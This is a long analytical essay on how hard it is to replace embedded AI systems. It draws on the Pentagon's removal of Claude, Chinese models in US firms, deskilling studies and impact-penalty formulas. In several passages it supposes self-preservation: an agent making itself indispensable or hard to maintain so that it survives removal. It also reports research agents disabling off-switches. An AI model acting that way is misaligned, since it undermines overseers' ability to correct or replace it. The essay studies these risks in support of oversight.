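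The truck factor is also one at the second billing company, where the agent preferred designs that only it could easily maintain. The formula counts changes but doesn't measure how clear they are, so an obscure file and a plain one get the same score.

Companies can raise a low truck factor with little work if they begin early. In both of the lower rows of the table, the engineers make seven changes, and assigning all seven to one person is enough to give the file a human author. But once an agent has created a file and changed it 40 times, an engineer has to make 33 changes before the formula counts them as an author too.

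## Pipelines and integrations, and the Pentagon's removal of Claude

The billing pipeline reads usage records from the storage servers and prices from the sales team's contract system, and it sends totals to the accounts and payment requests to two banks. A competitor could rewrite all of the pipeline's code in a week but would still have to reconnect each of these systems before sending an invoice.

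### How connections create dependence

Some steps in the pipeline are prompts to an AI model, not ordinary code. One prompt, which asks the model to read a new contract and find the discount, started as two sentences. When the model mistook a yearly discount for a monthly one, the agent added a line telling it to check. After two years the prompt has forty such lines, each correcting a mistake that this model made. A different model may not need them, and it will make mistakes they don't prevent.

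Staff also adapt to a model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes users who learned by trial and error which prompts work badly and which answers to double-check. After a switch, the people who built the most customised workflows have the most to relearn, and users may keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones.

Other programs depend on the pipeline through its interface, the fixed format in which they send requests and receive answers. Suppose the agent adds a lookup that returns what a customer owes. The sales team's dashboard starts to use it, and later so does a program that contacts late payers. The lookup happens to list the oldest debt first, and the second program comes to rely on that order, though nobody promised it. Once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable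 behaviors, a pattern engineers call Hyrum's law after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. A replacement can therefore follow the written specification exactly and still break a program that uses it.

Each connection also needs access rights, such as a password or a digital key. The owners of the bank link, the contract system and the accounts must each approve a new agent, and someone has to find and cancel every right the old one held. That is difficult if the agent worked under a person's account. In October 2026, WIRED reported an alleged case at the Pentagon, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. An Accenture contractor allegedly connected a personal Claude Code agent to a live computing environment, where it had administrative access through the contractor's credentials for about two months. It could reportedly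 deploy software and create cloud servers. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. An agent connected this way could easily be missing from an organisation's list of AI systems, and anything it had set up might keep running after someone closed the contractor's account.

Where security matters, an authority also has to approve the finished system. The approval typically covers one product in one setting, so a new model needs a new review even if it does the same job. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes "months and months and months".

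Users the builder never sees are the hardest to plan for. The coding tool Cursor offered a model under its own name, Composer 2, that was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Until then, programmers who used Composer 2 could depend on Moonshot's model without knowing it.

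### What shared standards carry over

Shared standards make some of this portable. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and its main rivals later adopted. Under the protocol, a system such as the contract database gives any connected agent a list of its tools, with a name, a plain-language description and an input format for each.

A shared standard can greatly reduce the number of connectors a company needs. Suppose a company wants to use any of three agents with 20 internal systems. If every pairing needs its own connector, engineers must write 3 × 20 = 60. With a shared standard, each agent and each system needs only one, for a total of 23. Adding a fourth agent would take 20 more connectors without the standard and one with it.

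But the standard does not specify when the new agent should use a tool. If the accounts system offers a tool described as "corrects a customer's balance", one model might use it only for refunds, while another might also use it to write off bad debts. Both would send correctly formatted requests. The standard can specify how an agent proves that it has access, but the bank still decides whether to give a new agent access.

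Instructions are also only partly portable. Many coding agents read a text file called AGENTS.md, kept with the code, that explains how to build and test the project and which conventions to follow. A successor can read the file immediately, but it contains only what somebody thought to write down, and another model may interpret the same words differently. The billing company could copy the forty corrections in its contract prompt just as easily, but it would have to test which of them still helped.

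These standards mainly reduce the cost of rebuilding, which makes up $600 of the $3,000 added to the billing company's replacement cost each month. They reduce the costs of relearning and recertifying much less.

### The order to remove Claude

The billing company could consider the cost of switching and decide to stay, but in 2026 the US Department of Defense had to switch by a deadline.

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's security requirements for classified work, and in July 2025 it announced a $200 million defence contract. By March 2026 it was still the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The military mainly used Claude to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them faster than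 an analyst could.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for removing Claude. In early March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

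A memo of 6 March implemented the designation by giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using the products on defence work. Only the department's chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical activities with "no viable alternative".

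An exemption like this favours whatever is hardest to replace. An agent that wanted to survive a removal order would do best to become indispensable to something critical before the order came. The agent in the first billing company has no such wish, but it might qualify for the same exemption after two years of good work.

### What had to be replaced

A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosts Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, but changing everything built around the model is slow.

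Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, is the best-documented example. Reuters reported in March, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code. One source expected that Palantir would have to choose another model and rebuild parts of the software. Elsewhere in the department, developers stood to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Some staff had already gone back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel. This kept the work going but reduced output, the effect of replacement that is easiest to overlook when someone asks only whether a service still exists.

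The department didn't know in advance how far the dependence extended. It ordered contractors, including major defence firms, to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic before winding it down.

One contractor told Reuters that recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. He also called the cost of replacing the models substantial but gave no figure.

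### Who resisted

Some people delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Others complied but thought the order wasteful.

Only part of this is lock-in. One IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. People who keep a product because they think it is better are not locked in. The developers who did not want to lose the agents they had built were closer to being locked in, because a rival would have had to be enough better to justify rebuilding them. People betting on a settlement had a different motive, since waiting is sensible when the order may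 soon lapse, even for someone who could switch easily. An inspector who saw only the missed deadlines would have trouble telling these motives apart, although the people involved could explain them.

Some officials were also considering how to make the removal reversible. They had to choose between moving quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them return to it quickly.

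None of these accounts describes Claude doing anything to prevent or delay its removal. That is some evidence that strong resistance to removing a model can build up even when the model does not seek it. But it is little evidence of how an agent with more freedom would behave, because Claude had few opportunities to resist. Kahn described its use on the classified networks as closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software, in tightly controlled places, and had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon.

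In the lawsuits over the designation, the government first argued that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, then abandoned the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account of the case. The federal appeals court in Washington still upheld one designation, 2–1, in September, reasoning that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. The court also cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused tasks, which Anthropic later resolved, but refusing a task is different from resisting removal.

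The court rejected Anthropic's argument that the law required a finding of malicious intent, which Hegseth had not made. The government could therefore exclude a supplier for what it might be able to do, without showing that it intended harm. A reversibility trigger based on replacement cost would also apply without proof of intent, though the court was judging a security risk, not how hard Claude was to remove. Such rules can still raise doubts about the motives of whoever applies them. A California court had struck down a second designation in August, finding that the government had used it to retaliate against Anthropic for speaking publicly.

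### How long removal took

Claude was still in use when the deadline passed around the start of September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the move was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether the figure counted systems, users, tasks or something else. He said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. A spokesperson later told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, which by MeriTalk's count was eight months after the designation.

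Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering in the week before the announcement, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24 summarised in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. They also said Claude was part of Maven, where it and other language models helped identify possible targets from data such as satellite images and drone footage. Kahn told the BBC that this deep integration had made Claude hard to remove quickly.

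TVN24's summary does not say when Claude left Maven. If Claude was still working there in those last weeks, Michael was wrong, but the late use TVN24 describes could have been elsewhere in the department. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to make the move sound easy. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and some people in the department had opposed the order from the start. It is unclear whether removing Claude from Maven, the most deeply integrated system, took a few months or the full eight. Either way, MeriTalk and TVN24 both report the department's confirmation that its use of Claude had ended.

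Even then, "ceased" may not have meant that all use had stopped. Asked in a television interview on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and said it was not being used for supply-chain activities either, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves open other uses but does not confirm any.

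Removal therefore took about eight months from the designation, which was over the six-month limit but well short of the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated. The contractor who had said only "months" was closer. Saunders's estimate was for certification, which can start before the other work is finished. Suppose rebuilding a set of workflows takes five months and certifying the result takes twelve. If the certifiers wait for the finished system, the switch takes 17 months. If they can review the new model while engineers rebuild, it takes 12, and if they have already approved that model for similar work, it may take little more than five. A forecast that is reasonable for an ordinary replacement can therefore be far too long when senior officials are pressing for a fast one.

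The Pentagon also had alternatives available. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and the Pentagon reached agreements with Google and xAI during the dispute. Reporters called the migration fast-tracked. The switch was probably also easier because the military used Claude much like a chatbot, and a tool that summarises reports is easier to replace than one that has been writing and running its own software for two years.

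Speed is only one part of reversibility, and there is little evidence of how well the service held up. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. The same week, an unnamed official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and did in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed restrictions on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which did not let users build agents, so the remark is not a fair comparison of the models. Neither statement measures what the department lost or gained. A removal drill, in which people switch a system off as a planned test and record the loss of service, could have provided a measurement.

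### How far the case carries

The Pentagon removed a supplier's model, and most of the people who had built the prompts and workflows around it were still there to rebuild them. At the billing company, the agent being replaced had built the systems around it.

The Pentagon is also an unusually powerful customer. It could order its contractors to change their software, give its own reviews priority and attract three leading AI companies as replacements. The billing company, with 3,000 customers, cannot order its bank to approve a new connection by September. But its auditors are likely to be quicker than the people who certify software for classified networks.

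Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake because any supplier can fall behind, a reason that does not depend on the dispute. The department now wants several models in use at once. This would cost more to maintain, but much of the certification and some of the relearning would be done before anyone needed to switch. It would also change what a monitor could infer from a system being hard to replace. In March 2026 the Pentagon was severely dependent on Claude, in large part because it had not yet put a second model on its classified networks. A system can become easier to replace because the customer has approved another one, even if the first system's behavior has not changed.

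### Chinese models in American companies

In November two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives described a similar problem in a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical values learned in training so that anyone can download and run the models. The chairs warned that if the Chinese models take root, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article in The Record.

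In the report's foreword, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party explain more specifically where the years come from, using the example of earlier technology. The Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE sold network equipment that was cheap and worked well. Years after a first official warning in 2012, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairs fear that AI will follow the same course, but they write that replacing the adapted models themselves can take months.

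Engineers at DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which the company had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs. DoorDash told the investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A company can therefore be locked into one use of a technology and almost free to leave the rest, and an average across all of them would describe neither situation well.

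DoorDash's six months is a forecast and the Pentagon's eight months is an actual result, but both are far below the several years in The Record's summary. Neither refutes the chairs' concern about what happens if companies keep building for several more years. Replacement cost at the billing company also starts low and becomes a problem as it grows. Early evidence suggests that AI models will not become as hard to remove as network equipment where a company knows what it is running and has a good substitute.

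Those conditions do not always hold. A technician can find a radio on a tower, but a customer may not know which model is inside a product, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into what it sells. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in each product, to make them easier to find. There may also be no good substitute. The highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Cursor has nevertheless told the committees that it will explore phasing out the Chinese models.

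IANS points out that a downloaded open-weight model can stay in use even if its developer later changes the terms for newer versions. Airbnb and DoorDash run their copies without a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, so no developer can end their service by cancelling a contract. This reduces the risk of suddenly losing the service, but not the work of replacing a model that an organisation has decided to remove.

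The chairs also allege an intention to create dependence, which the government did not allege in its case against Anthropic. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" meant to make reliance on Chinese technology last. This description doesn't prove what each developer wants, and the models themselves need not share that aim. If the chairs are right, people tried to make these models hard to leave. DoorDash could still stop most of its uses of them almost at once, while the Pentagon needed about eight months to leave Claude. One company's software and a military department are too different for a fair test, but an inspector who considered only removal time would have been more suspicious of Claude.

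## Institutional knowledge and human skill

Even if the billing company obtains every file its agent has produced, including the code, prompts, tests and list of access rights, replacing the agent could take months. The files may leave out some of the reasons behind the code, and the staff may not understand the reasons the files do give. After two years of leaving the work to an agent, the staff may also be out of practice at doing it themselves.

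### What a program's builders know

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers gain, with code and documents secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do a task and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

One of Naur's cases concerned a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A new group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. They had the full code, long design notes and personal advice from the original developers. Even so, several of their main proposals ignored existing facilities that the notes discussed at length. The original developers spotted these mistakes at once and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over without the original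 developers' advice. About ten years later, the original design was still visible, but unstructured additions had made it ineffective.

Suppose the billing pipeline rounds usage down to the full hour for fourteen customers. Any engineer can see this in the code. Naur thought that documents could not fully convey what such a rule corresponds to in the world, why it exists or how to adapt it when circumstances change. Here, a faulty meter had overcounted the customers' usage, and a sales manager promised them the rounding until the company replaced the meter. Someone who knows this can tell whether a fifteenth customer should get the same treatment and when to delete the rule.

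Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up. A dead program may still produce useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when they want a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He considered it strictly impossible to rebuild a theory from documents alone, and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the original problem afresh.

Naur's two cases are too few to show that rebuilding is impossible. He argued more fundamentally that using a theory means recognising when a new situation resembles an old one, and that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules. But language models also learn resemblances from examples, so a model might recover part of a theory by reading the code. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents that began with only the developers' code completed about a third of the later tasks without breaking earlier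 work, a rate too low for billing but well above zero.

The advice to start afresh is more attractive now that code takes little effort to write. But if the billing company gave a new agent its 3,000 contracts and ignored the old pipeline, the new pipeline would bill the fourteen customers in full, because the sales manager's promise isn't in any contract.

### Where an agent's reasons go

Naur assumed that the people who built a program would remember why they built it that way, but an agent may not. While the billing agent writes the rounding rule, the sales manager's message is in its model's context, but the next session may begin with only the files the agent can open. Without notes, the agent is like a series of new programmers who never meet, which is close to what happened to Naur's compiler.

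The message may survive in the session log, a record of the agent's instructions, commands and results. Logs can hold nearly everything, but they are long, and the company may delete them after a few months.

The agent may also keep a memory file, a set of notes that it reads at the start of each session. A line such as "group H: round usage down to the hour" would let it produce correct invoices, but a successor reading that line would learn nothing about the faulty meter. The file is institutional knowledge, like an experienced clerk's notebook. Even if the company can give the file to a successor, the successor will understand the rules only if the notes include the reasons for them.

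Sometimes no file contains the reason. The agent might have added the rounding to make fourteen test invoices match the old system's, without learning about the promise.

Working with agents can also lead people to write down more of what they know. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, describes developers turning their unwritten knowledge into instructions and standards for AI. A company that keeps these documents itself could depend less on both its staff and its current agent.

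If nobody wrote a reason down, the company has to find someone who remembers it or make a new decision. Running the old and new pipelines side by side would at least show where the hidden rules are, because the invoices would differ. If this produced 400 unexplained differences, each taking two hours to settle, the work would take 800 hours, or about five months for one full-time employee. Recording each reason at the time, at five minutes each, would have taken about 33 hours.

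In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey calls the lack of recorded goals, limits and reasons "intent debt". She recommends recording them when people make a decision, because they are difficult and sometimes impossible to recover later.

### Cognitive debt

Written reasons help only if somebody understands them. Storey, a computer scientist, taught a course in which student teams used AI to build software quickly. By week eight, one team's simple changes were breaking the program in unexpected places. The students blamed technical debt, the later problems caused by messy code and shortcuts. But Storey found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the program should work together. She calls this loss of shared understanding cognitive debt.

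Programmers and automated tools can look for technical debt in the code, but cognitive debt is in people's understanding, so even clean, well-tested software can have a lot of it. Reducing one can increase the other. For example, if the billing agent reorganises the whole pipeline over a weekend, the code may become easier to change, but the engineers' knowledge of it will be outdated. Osmani (2026) adds in *Comprehension Debt* that tidy code and passing tests give teams false confidence that they understand their system.

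Storey's warning signs include engineers who are reluctant to change the system, changes with surprising results, and newcomers who learn slowly despite good documentation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the same problem in his own projects. After he let AI add whole features without reviewing the code, he lost track of how the projects worked and found each new feature harder to plan. He adds that this often doesn't matter for simple code.

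*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand for its current or future work. By this definition, the billing company's debt depends on who will maintain the pipeline. The engineers need to know little about it while the agent makes every change well, but much more if they have to take over.

Some engineers object that cognitive debt is just a new name for poor discipline, since clear specifications and careful reviews should prevent it. In a blog post, Storey agrees in principle but replies that AI lets software change faster than a team can understand it. Others point out that managers have always relied on staff whose work they didn't fully understand, but this reliance is also why losing a key employee can be expensive.

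Experiments suggest that people understand code less well when AI writes it for them. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 participants complete two short coding tasks, such as writing an invoice calculator, one by themselves and one with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces of code. Participants found 11 percent more errors in the code they had written themselves, and worked 20 percent faster.

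*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with an agent. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code directly, and the rest used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

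All the students then had to extend their game without the agent. The agent group did about as well as the chatbot group because their better starting code made up for their weaker understanding. Low comprehension scores therefore don't prove that people will fail without the agent. But these students extended a small game they had just made, which is much easier than inheriting two years of billing exceptions.

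Storey suggests that engineers restore their understanding by explaining to each other the code they did not write, or by having an agent rebuild a feature in a different way so that they can study it. Naur recommended working closely with people who already know the program. Neither says how long this typically takes.

### Skill that people don't practise

An engineer can forget how one pipeline works and still be good at repairing pipelines in general. Losing that general skill would make every agent harder to replace, even with another agent, because someone has to judge the new agent's work.

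Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire such a skill when they use AI. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used a particular Python library and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower on average and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill the billing company's engineers would need if they had to take over.

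Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. The groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect who was in each group.

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, also measured memory. Among 55 students, those with ChatGPT scored higher on the programming tasks (89 percent against 69) but remembered less immediately afterwards (41 percent against 53). Two days later the scores were 39 and 52 percent, so the AI group had learned less but did not forget significantly faster. Both experiments concern skills that people fail to acquire, and do not show that experts lose skills they already have.

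The best-known evidence for that kind of loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who used a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of examinations done without it in the three months after.

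The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that some of these differences probably remained after statistical adjustment. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which could strongly affect how many they found.

A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while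 they had AI. After it was removed, their rate was not significantly different from their starting rate.

A modest loss would fit both results, so they are less contradictory than they look. Budzyń and colleagues' estimate is consistent with a fall of 11 to 47 percent in the odds of finding a growth. For experienced doctors, Pedersen and colleagues' data are consistent with anything from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, although the two studies counted different growths. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

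AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures. With so few doctors, differences in individual talent could explain the result.

No firm evidence yet shows that a few months of AI use erodes an expert's skill. But all these doctors kept performing examinations, whereas the billing company's engineers may not have repaired a pipeline themselves for two years. The usual remedy for lost skill is practice, but none of these studies measured how long recovery takes.

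A company may not notice the loss while its agent is working. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI even if one uses it to learn and the other to avoid practice. The difference appears to show in their results when contests ban AI. The billing company could run a similar test a few times a year by having its engineers fix a planted fault on a copy of the pipeline without the agent.

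### Whether better explanations solve the problem

Agents could also make handovers easier. Employees who resign may leave only a short note and overlap with their successors for only a few weeks. An agent can record the reason for every rule, answer questions at any hour and keep running until its replacement is ready.

But an agent can explain only what it has a record of or can work out. If someone asks about the rounding rule after the sales manager's message is gone, the agent may infer that the rule exists because the fourteen contracts charge by the full hour. That explanation sounds sensible, but it would lead a successor to keep the rule even after the company replaced the meter.

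Good explanations can help people understand code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a test of Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to newly generated code. Programmers who used it answered 90.2 percent of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0 percent for those who used an ordinary chatbot.

Just making explanations available seems to help much less. The agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment summarised its edits, yet its users understood their code less well. The six students who asked it to explain the project had the lowest average score of any prompting-style group, though six is too few to show that the explanations did harm. Students whose code had a lower proportion of comments also tended to understand it better. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 10 of 15 participants said GitHub Copilot had not helped them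 understand an existing program. Some had used it only to write code or search, and others found its explanations shallow.

Storey warns that AI-written documentation can make a team look as if it understands a system when it doesn't. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype in which engineers build guided paths through a system, linking user needs and design decisions to code and tests. AI suggests new stops and flags outdated ones, but people check the connections and write the story. This takes more effort than asking an agent for a manual, but people probably learn partly through that effort.

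None of these experiments compares an agent's handover with an employee's, or follows engineers taking over a system that an agent has run for years. The evidence supports a limited version of the argument for agents, that their explanations can shorten relearning if those explanations record the real reasons and people work through them before the agent leaves.

Requiring a written reason for every change would also make an agent's conduct easier to judge. The two billing companies can't learn much about their agents from missing reasons now, since one agent may have left them out because nobody asked for them and the other to make itself harder to replace. If both companies required a reason and a reviewer checked it against the original request, repeated omissions would be harder to excuse. They could still come from carelessness, but the company would know which changes to investigate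 while the people who requested them still remembered why.

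## How reversibility can be measured

The nine-month figure for the billing company is one engineer's estimate, but a reversibility trigger would need a figure that two inspectors could reach independently. Researchers who train agents have formulas for measuring lost options, and bank supervisors already require firms to plan and test how they would leave a supplier.

### Undoing one action at a time

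An inspector could begin by asking whether someone can undo each of the agent's actions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible already has the authority to bring it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents use, 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help, 75 of the new ratings matched the draft labels and 67 were more severe.

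In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Similarly, deleting a database table that an agent had created made the database look as it had before, but destroyed a row that someone had added since.

The billing company would face this problem on a larger scale. An engineer could reverse almost every change its agent made, because those changes are commits. But reversing two years of commits would also remove two years of contracts and tax rules, so an arrangement can be very hard to undo even if every action behind it was restorable.

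### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to train agents to avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room, without listing every kind of damage. The method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when its actions make some future states unreachable.

They first define how reachable state y is from state x:

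R(x; y) = γᴺ

N is the number of steps the best route takes, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. (If the outcome is uncertain, R is an average.) A state the agent is already in scores 1, and one it can never reach scores 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states, compared with a baseline:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states. Suppose that early on the billing agent rewrites the pipeline in custom code and deletes the old billing system. The table considers three possible arrangements, with a discount of 0.9 per month.

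| Arrangement | Months away without the rewrite | Months away after it | Reachability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to a rival | 2 | 9 | 0.81 − 0.39 = 0.42 |
| Return to the old system | 1 | Never | 0.90 − 0 = 0.90 |

The penalty is (0 + 0.42 + 0.90)/3 = 0.44. It would be the same whether the agent deleted the old system to save storage or to prevent the company from going back.

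With a discount factor of γ = 1, the formula measures only whether a state is reachable at all, so it ignores the seven extra months needed to reach the rival. Lock-in rarely makes a rival unreachable, so an inspector would need the discounted version. That version still leaves out money, a gap that Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge.

The example also departs from the original formula, in which Krakovna and colleagues measure what the *agent* can reach. The billing agent might be able to rewrite its own code in a plain style within a week, so by their formula it has closed off very little. The table instead gives the months the company would need without the agent's help, which is the time that matters for lock-in.

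### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure options by goals instead of states. They give the agent a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes R(s, a) − λ · Penalty/Scale, where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts and Scale is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all goals i.

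Suppose the billing agent has two extra goals, correcting customer records and reissuing old invoices, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Deleting the old system lowers the value of reissuing invoices to 6, so the penalty is 4/20 = 0.2 before multiplying by λ. Gaining permission to write to the customer database raises the value of correcting records to 14, and the penalty is again 0.2.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's options as well as losses, to discourage it from disabling its off-switch. An agent can achieve nothing once someone shuts it down, so disabling the switch increases its options, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. In their small simulated worlds, the agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while the agent penalised for both left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference with one of their own baselines.

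Attainable utility preservation therefore comes closer to measuring power-seeking than relative reachability does. But the formula penalises an agent for honestly requesting write access as much as for seizing it. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising gains can discourage desirable changes.

The formula also has to cover a long enough period. An agent using a version that compared only the next step also disabled the switch, because the shutdown was two steps away. The billing company's lock-in took two years to form, so a measure covering a shorter period could miss it.

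### Choosing a baseline

The result of both formulas depends on what the inspector compares the present with. Comparing it with the starting state can reward an agent for interfering. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it, since eating is irreversible. Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted can lead the agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have if the agent had never acted.

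Both teams avoid these problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But this baseline omits a lot when used to measure dependence. If an employee who understands the contracts resigns, they would have done so even if the agent had paused that day, so the penalty excludes the lost knowledge. Relearning it is the largest part of the billing company's replacement cost.

Doing nothing may also be harmful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway. After two years the billing agent is in a similar position, because the invoices stop if it does nothing. Almost anything it does will look harmless compared with stopping the invoices.

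Lindner and colleagues also warn that the useful range of λ can be very small. If λ is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty has little effect. An inspector who only wanted to measure reversibility could ignore λ, but would still need a list of possible states or goals. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a simulated grid.

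### Whether a restriction still works

Han and Boyle measure the supervisor's options instead of the agent's. They collect the interventions that would work into a feasible set:

F = {J : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u}

J is any intervention the supervisor has the authority to make within a stated budget of time and effort. Risk(J) is the worst-case probability that a prohibited effect happens within a set period despite J, allowing for the ways the agents might adapt. Service(J) is the useful work that continues. Somebody has to choose the risk ceiling ε and the service floor u. The system remains reversible as long as F contains at least one intervention.

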